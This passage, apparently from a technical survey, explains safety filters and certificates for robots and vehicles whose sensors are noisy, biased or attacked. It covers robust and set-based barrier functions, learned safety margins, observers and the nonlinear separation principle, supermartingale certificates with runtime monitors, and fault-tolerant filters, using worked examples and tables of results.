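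In the running example, x̂ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, so the true state lies between 0.8 and 1. The drift is worst at 1, and the command is weakest at 0.8. Combining these two worst cases gives u = −1.25, but no single state has both. Checking the drift and the command together at each state gives u = −1, which exactly stops the drift at x = 1.

The table compares the four filters on this plant. The last two columns give the point where the state settles.

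| Filter | Command at reading 0.9 | Exact sensor | Sensor 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.69 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Measurement-robust, ε = 0.1 | −1.33 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Robust, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | −1.25 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Set-based, ε = 0.1 | −1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The set-based filter is safe and restricts the machine the least of the three robust designs. On a line with one boundary nearby, the required push is in the same direction for every possible state.

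The proof for *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026), another set-based filter, depends on this property. *GUARDIAN* computes a worst-case clearance from danger, much as Lin and colleagues do. At each step, a neural network verifier bounds the states that could have produced the sensor's output. The filter keeps the proposed command if the clearance stays non-negative for all of these states. Otherwise, it applies the command with the best worst case. The proof assumes a single control input and one direction of control that is safe for every possible state. An aircraft near the edge of a runway meets this assumption, because steering towards the centre line helps whatever its exact position.

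### Why both approaches struggle near an obstacle

In front of an obstacle, different possible states can call for opposite commands. Put a pillar of radius r at the origin of a plane and a vehicle at (−p, y), to the left of it. The command is the vehicle's velocity (u₁, u₂). With h = p² + y² − r²,

ḣ = −2pu₁ + 2yu₂.

Driving forward lowers h, and driving sideways raises it only if the vehicle moves away from the horizontal axis. Suppose p is known exactly and the reading of y is off by at most ε. If the reading lies between −ε and ε, the vehicle could be on either side of the axis, so every sideways command lowers h for one of the possible positions. A set-based filter therefore can't use steering to raise h for all of them. It can only slow the vehicle down, so a vehicle heading straight for a goal behind the pillar stops in front of the pillar.

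An ordinary filter gets stuck like this only if the reading is exactly zero. For the set-based filter, the zone is 2ε wide, so a less accurate sensor makes the vehicle more likely never to arrive.

A point-based filter treats the reading as the position and steers to one side. If the reading is 0.05 but the vehicle is at −0.05, the vehicle has to cross the axis in front of the pillar. It passes safely if the margin is large enough, but a margin tuned for small errors leads to collisions when the errors grow.

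### Learning a robust barrier function from demonstrations

All these filters need a function h that satisfies the stricter condition, and finding one by hand is harder than finding an ordinary barrier function. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) trains one from sensor outputs and commands recorded while an expert drives safely. The method also needs a model of the plant and an estimator that turns outputs into states, each with a known error bound.

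Their *robust output control barrier function* subtracts two margins from c(x̂, u). One is the estimator's error bound times Lipschitz constants, with a part that grows with |u|, as in the condition of Dean and colleagues. The other covers errors in the plant model. Training looks for a smooth h that satisfies three kinds of constraint:

- h is at least γ_safe at recorded states well inside the data;
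- h is at most −γ_unsafe at states around the edge of the data;
- the robust condition holds with a margin γ_dyn at each recorded output, using the command that the expert gave there.

The expert never has to demonstrate a crash, because the program labels the outermost recorded states as unsafe. It finds them by checking which states rarely appear among other states' nearest neighbours. The expert's command shows that a suitable command exists, so the program doesn't have to search over all commands. Recordings in which the expert steers clearly away from danger are the most useful because they satisfy the condition with a margin.

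When h is a neural network, training replaces the constraints with penalties, as in the joint training methods described earlier. The Lipschitz argument for grids of samples can then extend the result from the samples to the states between them. If every state near the edge is within a distance τ of an unsafe sample, the argument requires τ < γ_unsafe/L_h, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. A similar condition with γ_safe ensures that the safe set is not too small.

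The requirement for the robust condition is stricter, because the estimator may have misplaced the recorded states by up to Δ. Let L_Y be the Lipschitz constant of the map from states to outputs, and L_q that of the robust condition as a function of the output. For a system that does not change with time, the requirement is

L_q L_Y (τ + Δ) ≤ γ_dyn.

More recordings reduce τ but not Δ, so a poor estimator can make the proof impossible however much data there is.

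Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car had to keep to its lane. The barrier function h was a network with layers of 32 and 16 units. The controller applied the smallest steering command that satisfied the robust condition, so training h also determined the controller. In the first test, the controller received the exact state. On a course not in the training data, one run ended in a collision.

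In the second test, an 18-layer image network estimated the car's distance from the lane's centre, with an assumed error bound of 0.1. The controller still received the exact speed and heading error. Relative to the expert, which had exact readings in both tests, this controller strayed further from the lane's centre than the one in the first test.

These tests are not backed by a proof. With the values from the camera test, γ_dyn = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, the density requirement needs L_q L_Y ≤ 0.1 even with unlimited data. Lindemann and colleagues set the Lipschitz constants in the robust condition to round values instead of deriving them from the trained network. Those constants depend on how fast ∇h changes, and sampling was the only general method they knew for bounding this in a deep network. They acknowledge that satisfying all the conditions may be impossible in practice.

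In their 2022 survey, Dawson and colleagues wrote that they were "not aware of any published work learning" measurement-robust barrier functions. They expected such work to follow, because the usual training losses are easy to adapt to the stricter condition. In a 2021 preprint, Lindemann and colleagues had already trained a closely related function that uses the same kind of margin.

### Taking the worst case of the drift only

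In August 2026, Rober and colleagues proposed a filter that combines the two approaches. It uses the worst possible value of the terms without u, but evaluates the control term only at the estimate:

min over s of [∇h(s)·f(s) + α(h(s))] + ∇h(x̂)·g(x̂)u ≥ 0,

where s ranges over the states that the reading allows. In front of the pillar, this filter can choose a side, because it considers only one steering direction. In the running example it applies u = −1.11 at the reading 0.9. The state settles at 0.95 with the low sensor and at 0.81 with an exact one, so the filter lies between the set-based and the measurement-robust designs.

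The ordinary condition can now fail at the true state only if the command has a less favourable effect there than at the estimate x̂. Rober and colleagues therefore add a check after the filter has chosen its command. Let G be the largest amount by which the command's effect on ḣ at a possible state could fall short of its effect at x̂. If the left-hand side of the condition is at least G, the ordinary condition holds at every possible state. The system stays safe if the check passes at every moment.

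The check can fail even when the filter keeps the state safe. As with an ordinary filter, the left-hand side is exactly zero whenever the filter has to intervene, unless another constraint forces a larger correction. When the left-hand side is zero, the check passes only if G is also zero. In the example, G = 0.2|u|, so the check fails whenever the filter pushes back. Requiring the check to pass in advance would restore the guarantee, but it means taking the worst drift and the worst control effect separately, which is the overcautious shortcut from robust optimisation.

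### Learning the correction

The worst-case drift takes time to compute and is often more pessimistic than necessary. Rober and colleagues replace it with a neural network ρ, and the filter enforces

c(x̂, u) ≥ ρ(x̂, ε).

The network takes an error bound for each state variable as input, so one network can work with sensors of different accuracy. The barrier function h stays fixed, and only the margin is learned.

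In the first of two training stages, the network learns to reproduce the margin of the worst-case filter, which is the drift terms at the estimate minus their minimum over the possible states. At the reading 0.9 in the running example, the margin is −1.24 − (−2) = 0.76. A gradient search from several random starting points finds the minimum for each training example.

In the second stage, the program simulates whole journeys with constant, randomly chosen reading errors and differentiates through the simulation. The loss penalises true positions that come too close to the obstacle, departures from the proposed command, and large values of ρ. The network can therefore reduce its margin where the simulated journeys stay safe without it.

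### Simulations and a robot test

The first simulated vehicle moves in a plane and controls its acceleration. It has to pass an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres to reach a goal directly behind the obstacle. Position readings are off by up to ε and velocity readings by up to ε/2. Rober and colleagues ran 1,000 journeys per filter at each of six values of ε from 0 to 0.5, with a limit of 20 seconds per journey.

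Both set-based filters had trouble choosing a side. The duality-based one was slow and sometimes ran out of time. GUARDIAN ran out of time more often and allowed collisions, because the task violates its assumption of a common safe direction. Among the point-based filters, the one with γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 allowed collisions at larger errors, and the one with both constants at 1 was slow even at small errors. The adaptive filter of Daş and colleagues had no collisions up to an error of 0.2, but it failed increasingly often from 0.3 upwards. The worst-case drift filter and the learned filter had no collisions at any error level, and the learned filter was as fast as the adaptive one at errors of 0.1 and 0.2.

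The second vehicle was the twelve-state quadrotor described earlier, which also had to stay within tilt and altitude limits. GUARDIAN could not be run on it because the clearance function takes too much computation with so many state variables. At ε = 0.1, the quadrotor had no collisions with any of the robust filters. The table gives the results at ε = 0.3.

| Filter | Collisions | Out of time | Mean time to goal | Computation per step |
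|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Robust, constants 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Robust, constants 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Robust, adaptive | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Duality-based | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case drift | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned correction | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The adaptive filter barely outperformed the ordinary one, although it was designed to adjust to the size of the error. The duality-based filter is less cautious here than in the plane, and its journeys are only about 0.1 seconds longer than the learned filter's. Its main drawback is that each step takes about 80 times as long to compute.

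Even a perfect record is limited evidence of safety, because if the true collision rate were 0.3 per cent, 1,000 independent journeys would still all pass without a collision about one time in twenty. The test errors were also constant offsets drawn at random, the same kind of error the learned filter was trained on. An error that changes during the flight could be more harmful.

The test described earlier on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, included one such changing error, because the robot's position estimate fell further behind as it walked. The learned filter received an error bound that grew during each trial to cover both this drift and the constant sideways offset. With this filter, the robot stayed clear of both obstacles in all ten trials, compared with seven out of ten with the ordinary filter. It kept its estimated position farther from the second obstacle than from the first,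 because the bound had grown by then.

Rober and colleagues state that the learned filter "inherits no formal safety guarantee". The network can return too small a margin at readings unlike those in its training data. Comparing its margins with the worst-case margin could not restore a proof, because the second training stage is designed to produce smaller ones. A proof would need a direct check with the reading error as an extra variable, which for the quadrotor means a query with 24 inputs.

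## What changes when the state must be estimated from partial measurements?

Many machines measure only part of their state x. A pendulum may have an angle sensor but no velocity sensor, so its controller has to infer the velocity from how the angle changes. An *observer* does this by running a model of the plant alongside the real one. It compares the model's predicted sensor output with the actual output and uses the difference to correct its state estimate x̂. The error e = x̂ − x now depends on its earlier values, so it can't take a new worst-case value at every step, but its size depends on the observer, the sensor noise and often the controller.

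### Why two good parts can fail together

For a linear plant, an engineer can design the observer and controller separately because any stable observer works with any stabilising controller, a result called the *separation principle*. *Output-Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems using Control Contraction Metrics and Convex Optimization* (2014) points out that this principle does not generally hold for nonlinear systems.

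For example, take the plant

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁²(x₂ + u),  ẋ₂ = −x₂,

with a sensor that measures only x₁. If the controller knows both states, u = −x₂ leaves ẋ₁ = −x₁, and every trajectory converges to zero. The observer can simply copy the second equation, so its error in x₂ shrinks like e^(−t) whatever the controller does. But suppose the controller uses the estimate of x₂, which starts out too low by d. Then

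ẋ₁ = −x₁ + d x₁² e^(−t),

and x₁ goes to infinity in finite time whenever d times its starting value exceeds 2. From x₁ = 5 with d = 1, this takes about 0.26 time units. By then the estimation error has shrunk by less than a quarter.

If the product is below 2, the system converges. This fits a general result in *A Separation Principle on Lie Groups* (Bonnabel, Martin and colleagues, 2010) that the separation principle still holds for nonlinear systems near a steady state. A faster observer would enlarge the safe range in the example, but *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fast observer's estimates can overshoot sharply at the start, which can itself drive the state to infinity.

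Gokhale and colleagues prove a separation principle for *contracting* systems, in which any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. The plant must contract at a rate c_K under exact state feedback, and the observer must contract at a rate c_O for any commands and outputs. An estimate that equals the true state must remain equal to it. The controller must be Lipschitz with constant ℓ_K, and the plant must be Lipschitz in the command with a constant ℓ_u that is valid at every state. If all these conditions hold, the combined system converges from every starting state and estimate. The example has no such ℓ_u, because the effect of u grows like x₁².

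The theorem assumes an exact sensor output, but its proof extends to noise. If noise of size at most v̄ shifts the observer's rate of change by at most ℓ_y v̄, the estimation error settles below ℓ_y v̄/c_O, and the state settles within ℓ_u ℓ_K ℓ_y v̄/(c_K c_O) of the target.

### One certificate for the plant and the observer

Yang and colleagues do not rely on separation. They train a controller, an observer and a certificate together, and the certificate covers the plant and the observer at once. With a network χ for the correction and a sensor output y = s(x), their observer is

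x̂⁺ = F(x̂, u) + χ(x̂, y − s(x̂)) − χ(x̂, 0).

If the estimate is correct, the two network terms cancel and the next estimate is correct too. The controller has the same form as for state feedback, but it takes both the estimate and the output as inputs, u = π(x̂, y). For linear plants with a standard quadratic cost, the best controller needs only the estimate, but here the output helps the controller distinguish between true states that have the same estimate.

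The certificate V(x, e) takes the true state x and the estimation error e as inputs. It must satisfy V(x⁺, e⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x, e) throughout the certified region, and the next pair (x⁺, e⁺) must stay in the box B. The proof therefore accounts for the interaction that caused the failure in the example. If a wrong estimate pushes the state away from the target faster than the estimate improves, V rises and verification fails.

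Training uses the same counterexample search as for state feedback but adds a loss term for the distance between x̂⁺ and x⁺ at random pairs. Without this term, training easily diverged and the observer became unstable. In both tests, V is quadratic, and the controller and observer have two or three layers of eight units.

| | Pendulum | Planar quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | angle only | six lidar rays |
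| Inputs to V | 4 | 8 |
| Box for the state | 72°, 1.26 rad/s | height ±0.1 m, tilt 36°, 0.2 m/s, 0.63 rad/s |
| Box for the estimation error | 18°, 0.31 rad/s | 0.05 m, 18°, 0.1 m/s, 0.31 rad/s |
| Verification time | 94 s | 8.9 h |

The quadrotor must stay one metre above the ground, and its lidar measures the distance to the ground along each ray, up to five metres. Sum-of-squares methods can't handle this sensor because its formula is not a polynomial. Yang and colleagues describe both results as the first formal neural certificates for these output-feedback tasks.

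With full state feedback, verification took 33 seconds for the pendulum and 1.1 hours for the quadrotor. The estimation error makes verification slower. In simulation, the quadrotor also recovered from most states that were inside the box but outside the certified region. In one run, the initial height estimate was off by half a metre, ten times the error that the box allows.

### Two paths for sensor noise

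Yang and colleagues state that in their setting "there are only uncertainties in the initial conditions". The controller doesn't know the starting state, but each measurement equals s(x) exactly. The estimation error converges to zero because no new error enters the loop. The certificate therefore covers error in the initial state estimate but not measurement noise.

Now let the output be y = s(x) + v, with |v| ≤ v̄. The noise enters at two points:

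- The observer computes its correction from s(x) + v − s(x̂). This changes the next estimate, and through it all later commands.
- The controller receives s(x) + v directly. This changes the current command, and so the next state and the observer's prediction of it.

Let L_χ and L_y be the Lipschitz constants of χ and the controller with respect to the output. As before, L_u is the largest shift in the next state per unit of command. The noise moves x⁺ by at most L_u L_y v̄ and x̂⁺ by at most (L_u L_y + L_χ)v̄. The error e⁺ is the difference between the two, so it moves by at most the sum of these amounts. The decrease condition becomes

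V(x⁺, e⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x, e) + L_V(3L_u L_y + L_χ)v̄.

The certified region stays invariant if the last term is at most κρ and the noise can't push the next pair out of B. The state and the estimate then approach a residual set instead of the target. The existing certificates may therefore tolerate a little noise, but Yang and colleagues do not calculate how much.

The two paths respond differently to different kinds of noise. In this example, the plant is x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u with y = x + v, and the observer is x̂⁺ = 1.1x̂ + 0.1u + ℓ(y − x̂), whose error follows e⁺ = (1.1 − ℓ)e + ℓv. The table gives the state's final distance from zero when ℓ = 0.6 and the noise has size 0.1.

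| Controller | Constant offset | Noise that changes sign at every step |
|---|---|---|
| u = −3y, direct path only | 0.15 | 0.017 |
| u = −3x̂, observer path only | 0.18 | 0.007 |

The observer smooths out fast noise but slightly amplifies a constant offset.

Training with exact outputs does not reward the networks for smoothing out noise. In this example, the extra loss term for the observer is smallest at ℓ = 1.1, which removes any starting error in one step. But with noise that changes sign at every step, the estimation error is 1.1 times the noise at ℓ = 1.1 and only 0.4 times the noise at ℓ = 0.6. A controller trained on exact outputs can also learn to depend heavily on the outputs it receives through the direct path. Only the general penalty on the size of the weights counters this.

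To prove that a trained set of networks tolerates the noise, a verifier would have to run the direct check described earlier for reading errors, with v as the extra input. Outside a small inner set, V(x⁺, e⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x, e) would have to hold for every permitted v, and no permitted v could take the system out of the box or the inner set. The pendulum query would have five inputs instead of four. If each lidar ray has its own error, the quadrotor query would have 14 inputs instead of eight, and the eight-input query already took 8.9 hours.

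### Learned observers with their own certificates

A less expensive approach is to certify the observer separately and pass its error bound to a controller that tolerates errors of that size. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, learn a plant model, an observer and a certificate V(x, x̂) from data. The certificate compares two trajectories and must satisfy V ≥ a|x − x̂|² for a constant a > 0. Apart from model error, it falls at a rate α, except for a rise of at most r|v|² due to output noise. This gives

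|x − x̂| ≤ √(V₀/a) e^(−αt/2) + √(r/(αa)) v̄ + √(Δ/(αa)),

where V₀ is the starting value of V and Δ collects the errors of the learned model and observer. A similar term covers errors in the command that the observer receives.

For a bicycle following a curved path, the settings were a = 0.2, α = 1 and r = 5, so the guaranteed estimation error is five times the noise. The model error matters even more because it enters the bound under a square root, so Δ = 0.0001 alone adds 0.022. The bound depends on the largest model error anywhere in the region, which can be large even when the average training loss is small.

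The tests used random noise. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of a chaotic system, the typical error after the first second was 2.48, compared with 2.59 for an earlier neural observer. None of the tests had a feedback controller. The bicycle, for instance, followed a fixed sequence of steering commands.

*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a plant that is linear except for an unknown term K, which combines nonlinear effects and outside disturbances. The observer estimates both the state and K. Its certificate is a quadratic function of the estimation error, and the proof assumes that K changes at a rate of at most M_w.

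The certificate is valid only if a matrix built from the network's weights has all negative eigenvalues. Enforcing this throughout training is slow, so the method first trains on sampled error states and then adjusts the weights until the matrix condition holds. For a model of the X-29 aircraft and a network with 576 hidden units, this cut training time from 2,210 to 895 seconds. Even a 128-unit network was too large for a direct solver.

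The observer also improved control in simulation. For a quadrotor landing through the air cushion near the ground, the tracking error fell from 2.20 metres with a basic controller to 0.15 metres. For an underwater vehicle crossing a vortex street, it fell from 1.49 to 0.05 metres. But the certificate covers only the estimation error, and according to the paper, the proposed extension to neural controllers still needs closed-loop validation.

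The certificate also assumes that the output is exactly y = Cx. The network receives the output error divided by a small number μ. A smaller μ reduces the effect of the unknown term but amplifies sensor noise. With μ = 0.01, noise of 0.001 reaches the network as 0.1. Wang, Liu and colleagues list severe noise as a limitation.

In the test closest to a sensor error, they changed both the plant matrix A and the sensor matrix C by up to 50 per cent. At the largest change, the aircraft stayed within its limits in 56 of 100 trials with the large network and in 49 with a linear observer. That difference is too small to show an advantage. In the trials that succeeded, the mean tracking error was 0.012 metres with the network and 0.205 metres with the linear observer.

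### Backup barrier functions

van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, include sensor noise from the start. They also deal with weak motors, which can leave an ordinary safety filter without a permitted command. Their method needs a *backup controller* that respects the motor's limits and keeps the system inside a small safe region, the *backup set*. At each moment, the filter simulates the backup controller for the next T seconds. It lets the machine leave the backup set only if the simulation stays safe and ends back inside the set.

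The simulation starts from the estimate, which may be wrong by up to δ(t). Van Wijk and colleagues therefore surround the simulated trajectory with a tube that contains the true one. After τ seconds its radius is at most

δ(t) e^((L_f + L_g ū)τ),

where L_f and L_g are Lipschitz constants of the plant's functions f and g, and ū is the largest backup command. The whole tube must stay safe and end inside the backup set.

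The proof assumes that the noise has a known bound v̄, that the estimation error has a known bound inside the backup set, and that the backup controller keeps the system in that set despite the wrong commands this error can cause. Under these assumptions, a safe command within the motor's limits always exists. If the filter's optimisation finds no solution, the machine switches to the backup controller.

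In the first of two versions, the proof covers a backup manoeuvre that follows the simulated states for T seconds without new measurements. In the second, it covers a backup controller that keeps using corrected estimates, and the tube also allows for the effect of future corrections.

In one simulation, a cart's position must stay within 2 units of zero. The sensor measures only position, with noise up to 0.02, and the first estimate may be off by 0.2. The plant is linear, so van Wijk and colleagues can calculate δ(t) from the observer's equations. With their settings, it falls to about 0.042, roughly twice the noise. As δ(t) falls, the radius of the tube at the end of the two-second simulation shrinks from 0.48 to about 0.10, and the filter becomes less cautious. The cart stayed safe, although the simulation left out a term of the condition that accounts for changes in the final margin.

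In the second simulation, a spacecraft must not rotate faster than 0.1 radians per second. An ordinary backup filter that treated the estimate as the true state let the spacecraft exceed this limit, while the new filter kept it within the limit. Van Wijk and colleagues assumed the error bound δ(t) here instead of deriving it. The bound falls to 0.003 radians per second, although the gyroscope noise may be as large as 0.01. It held for the noise in the simulation, but a constant gyroscope offset of 0.01 around the spacecraft's axis of symmetry would break it, because the estimate of that rotation would settle about 0.01 from the true value.

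### Does the error bound survive a new controller?

For the cart, the same error bound δ(t) holds with any controller, including a neural network. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's cancels the command, so the estimation error depends only on the starting error and the noise.

In a nonlinear plant, the controller affects the estimation error because it determines which states the system passes through. For the observer of Wang, Liu and colleagues, M_w is the assumed limit on how fast the unknown term K changes. K depends on the state, so a controller that moves the machine faster can push this rate above M_w. Van Wijk and colleagues define their error bound for a particular closed loop, so the bound has to be checked again if the controller changes.

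Bae and colleagues' bound holds only while the state and the estimate stay in the training region. The controller relies on the estimate to keep the state there, so each guarantee depends on the other. Both can still hold if there is some margin. Suppose a controller keeps the state at least 0.05 inside the region's edge as long as the estimation error is below 0.05, and the observer keeps the error below 0.04 as long as the state and estimate stay in the region. If both conditions hold at the start, neither can fail first, so both hold permanently.

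The bicycle observer would need noise below 0.008 to guarantee an error of at most 0.04, even with a perfect model and first estimate. With Δ = 0.0001, the noise limit falls to about 0.0035. A joint certificate V(x, e) with v as an input would not need a separate error bound, but changing the controller would require verifying the certificate again.

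## What if the error is random, or chosen by an attacker?

The worst-case methods described so far need a number ε that the reading error never exceeds. Gaussian noise, the usual model of random sensor noise, has no such limit, although large errors are rare. An attacker who takes over a satellite-navigation receiver can make it report any position. For random noise, a certificate can still bound the probability of failure. Against an unlimited attack on one sensor, the controller needs other sensors that the attacker can't reach.

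### Functions that fall on average

With unbounded random noise, V can't fall at every step, because an unlucky error can always raise it. The certificate instead requires that V is never negative and that its average next value is no higher than its present value:

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x),

where E is the average over the noise. A sequence of values with this property is a *supermartingale*. The probability that such a sequence ever reaches a level λ is at most V(x₀)/λ, where x₀ is the starting state. If the probability were higher, V would rise on average between the start and the moment it reached λ.

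*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target. Each step moves it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and 0.01 further away with probability 1/4. The distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, so it is a supermartingale. Because the average fall is always at least 0.005, the robot comes within one unit of the target with probability 1, after 1,800 steps on average.

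If there is a ditch 0.05 units behind the starting point, using the distance as V bounds the probability of falling in by 10/10.05, or 99.5 per cent, which is useless. A better choice is V = 3ᵏ, where k is how many steps the robot is behind its starting point. A slip triples V and a forward step divides it by three, so the average next value is ¼ × 3V + ¾ × V/3 = V. V starts at 1 and equals 3⁵ = 243 at the ditch, so the robot falls in with probability at most 1/243, or about 0.4 per cent.

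*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that train a controller and such a certificate together. To prove safety with probability p, V must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state, and must not rise on average wherever V ≤ 1/(1 − p). If V also falls by at least a fixed amount on average outside the goal, it proves that the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least p.

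Training uses the same counterexample loop as for Lyapunov functions, but verification is harder. The average of a neural network's output over random noise has no known general formula, so an ordinary solver can't check the condition directly. Instead, the verifier bounds the average with interval arithmetic. It checks a slightly stricter condition on a grid, then uses Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the states in between.

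*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) extends the approach to continuous time, for a controller that is already fixed. If the certificate V is at most α at the start and at least β in the unsafe set, the system avoids the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − α/β.

### Noise in the plant and noise in the sensor

In all three of these works, a random disturbance affects the plant's next state, but the controller reads the present state exactly. Their certificates are therefore exact-state certificates, even though they give probabilities. Work on estimators and output feedback is more likely to include noisy or missing measurements. For example, *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) studies safe control with incomplete state information.

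A supermartingale can cover independent sensor noise if the average is over the reading error e:

E[V(F(x, π(x + e)))] ≤ V(x).

Take the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u with u = −3x, which must keep |x| ≤ 0.3 and starts at zero. Let each reading have an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.1. The next state is then 0.8x − 0.3e. With V = exp(100x²), the average next value of V exceeds the present one by at most 0.105, wherever the state is. Adding 0.105 for each remaining step turns V into a supermartingale over a fixed number of steps T. V starts at 1 and equals exp(9) ≈ 8,100 at the limit, so the probability of leaving within T steps is at most

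(1 + 0.105T)/8,100,

or about 1.3 per cent for 1,000 steps. This bound has to specify a time. At every step there is some small chance of an error large enough to push the state out, so over unlimited time the state leaves with probability 1.

### The same errors in a different order

The average in this proof assumes that each error is independent of the state and of earlier errors. A constant bias violates this assumption. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.25 too low. About one Gaussian reading in 80 is off by at least that much, but here the error repeats at every step. The next state is 0.8x + 0.075, so x passes the limit of 0.3 after eight steps and settles at 0.375. The bound of 1.3 per cent is correct for independent noise but does not apply to this sensor.

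An attacker can also choose each error after seeing the state. The table compares such errors with a constant offset and with errors whose signs are random and independent, for two plants from earlier sections. Every error has size 0.1 for the first plant and 0.01 for the second. The entries give the final distance from zero, which is a root-mean-square value when the errors are random.

| Reading error | x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, u = −3x | x⁺ = 0.1x + 0.05u, u = −20x |
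|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| Independent random sign | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| Sign chosen from the state | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Worst-case bound | 0.15 | 0.10 |

For the first plant, a constant offset is as harmful as any attack of the same size. For the second plant, the most harmful error changes sign at every step, along with the state. Half of the attacker's errors are then positive and half negative, as with fair coin tosses, so a test that checks only their average and size would not detect the attack. The state still ends up more than four times as far from zero as it typically does with random signs.

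The worst-case bound covers all of these cases as long as every error stays within ε, even if the attacker knows the controller and the true state. If the errors are independent, the bound is three or four times larger than the typical distance.

### Can a monitor detect a wrong noise model?

A probability bound can also fail if the noise changes once the machine is in use. Giacobbe and colleagues designed a monitor that raises an alarm when a supermartingale certificate no longer fits the observed motion. The monitor works like a gambler who bets that the certificate is wrong, starting with one unit of money and choosing a stake before each step.

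In the robot example, one permitted stake multiplies the money by 1.75 after a slip and by 0.75 after a forward step. If the slip probability is 1/4, the value assumed in the certificate, the average factor is exactly 1, so the money is a supermartingale. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of going off falsely, however long the monitor runs. If a steeper slope raises the slip probability to 1/2, the money typically grows by about 15 per cent per step and reaches 100 units after about 34 steps.

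Giacobbe and colleagues assume that the monitor observes the exact state. In the robot example, the monitor would detect a more slippery hill but not a constant offset in the position reading, because it uses only the change in distance from one step to the next, and the offset cancels out.

### A known list of suspect sensors

*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) combines random noise with attacks of unlimited size. Gaussian noise affects both the plant and the sensors. An attacker also controls one of m subsets of the sensors and can add anything to their outputs. The controller is given the list of subsets but not which one the attacker controls.

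For each subset, the controller runs an *extended Kalman filter*, an observer that uses the noise levels and a linear approximation of the plant to set the strength of its corrections. Filter i ignores every sensor in subset i, so whichever subset the attacker controls, one filter uses only uncompromised sensors. The method assumes that this filter's estimate x̂ᵢ stays within a distance Δᵢ of the true state with high probability.

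One barrier function h serves all the filters. For each filter, the command u must satisfy

∇h·(f + gu) + h(x̂ᵢ) − h̄ᵢ + cᵢ ≥ Δᵢ|∇h·KᵢSᵢ|,

with ∇h, f and g evaluated at x̂ᵢ. The number h̄ᵢ is the largest value of h within Δᵢ of the safe set's boundary. If h(x̂ᵢ) is above it, the true state can't be on the boundary. The matrix Sᵢ turns a state into the outputs of the sensors that filter i uses, and the gain Kᵢ turns output errors into corrections. The right-hand side is the most that an estimation error of size Δᵢ can lower h through those corrections. The term cᵢ is the average effect of the measurement noise on h, which depends on the second derivatives of h.

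If some command satisfies all m conditions, the controller applies the smallest such command. It doesn't have to identify the uncompromised sensors, because this command also satisfies the condition for the uncompromised filter. A compromised sensor can make the command more cautious than necessary, and it can also make the conditions impossible to satisfy together.

### Discarding conflicting estimates

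To resolve such conflicts, the controller runs an additional filter for each pair of subsets, ignoring the sensors in both. Two subsets therefore require three filters in total, and ten require 55. If no command satisfies every condition, the controller looks for two estimates that differ by at least a threshold a. It compares each with the estimate from their pair's filter and discards it if the difference is a/2 or more. This always discards at least one, because two estimates that far apart can't both be less than a/2 from the same point.

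For example, suppose a vehicle has three position receivers, any one of which may be false. The true position is 2.0 and the receivers report 2.0, 2.0 and 2.6. If each filter averages the receivers it uses, the filters that ignore receivers 1, 2 and 3 give 2.3, 2.3 and 2.0. With a = 0.1, the first and third estimates conflict. The filter that ignores both receivers 1 and 3 uses only receiver 2 and gives 2.0, so the controller discards the first estimate. It compares the second and third estimates in the same way and discards the second. This leaves the third estimate, 2.0, which is correct.

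The list of subsets has to be right. If receivers 2 and 3 both report 2.6, the same rule discards the two estimates that use receiver 1 and keeps 2.6.

If a conflict remains after these comparisons, the controller discards the estimates that fit their own sensors worst until it finds a command that works for all the others. The safety theorem assumes this step is unnecessary, because it requires such a command to exist whenever the estimates left after the comparisons agree to within their thresholds.

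### Training the barrier for every filter

The barrier h is a neural network trained with a three-part loss. The first part penalises safe training states where h is negative, to make the certified set large. The second penalises unsafe states where h is positive. The third covers training states near or outside the certified boundary. For each of these states, the program looks for the smallest command that satisfies the conditions of all m filters, then penalises any remaining violation. The controller is the online optimisation, so only the barrier is a network.

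The third part evaluates all m conditions at the same state. In use, the estimates can differ by up to the threshold a before the controller discards any of them. In front of an obstacle, they can require opposite steering commands, as with set-based filters. A loss of zero doesn't rule this out, and the theorem assumes that it doesn't happen.

### The robot and the spacecraft

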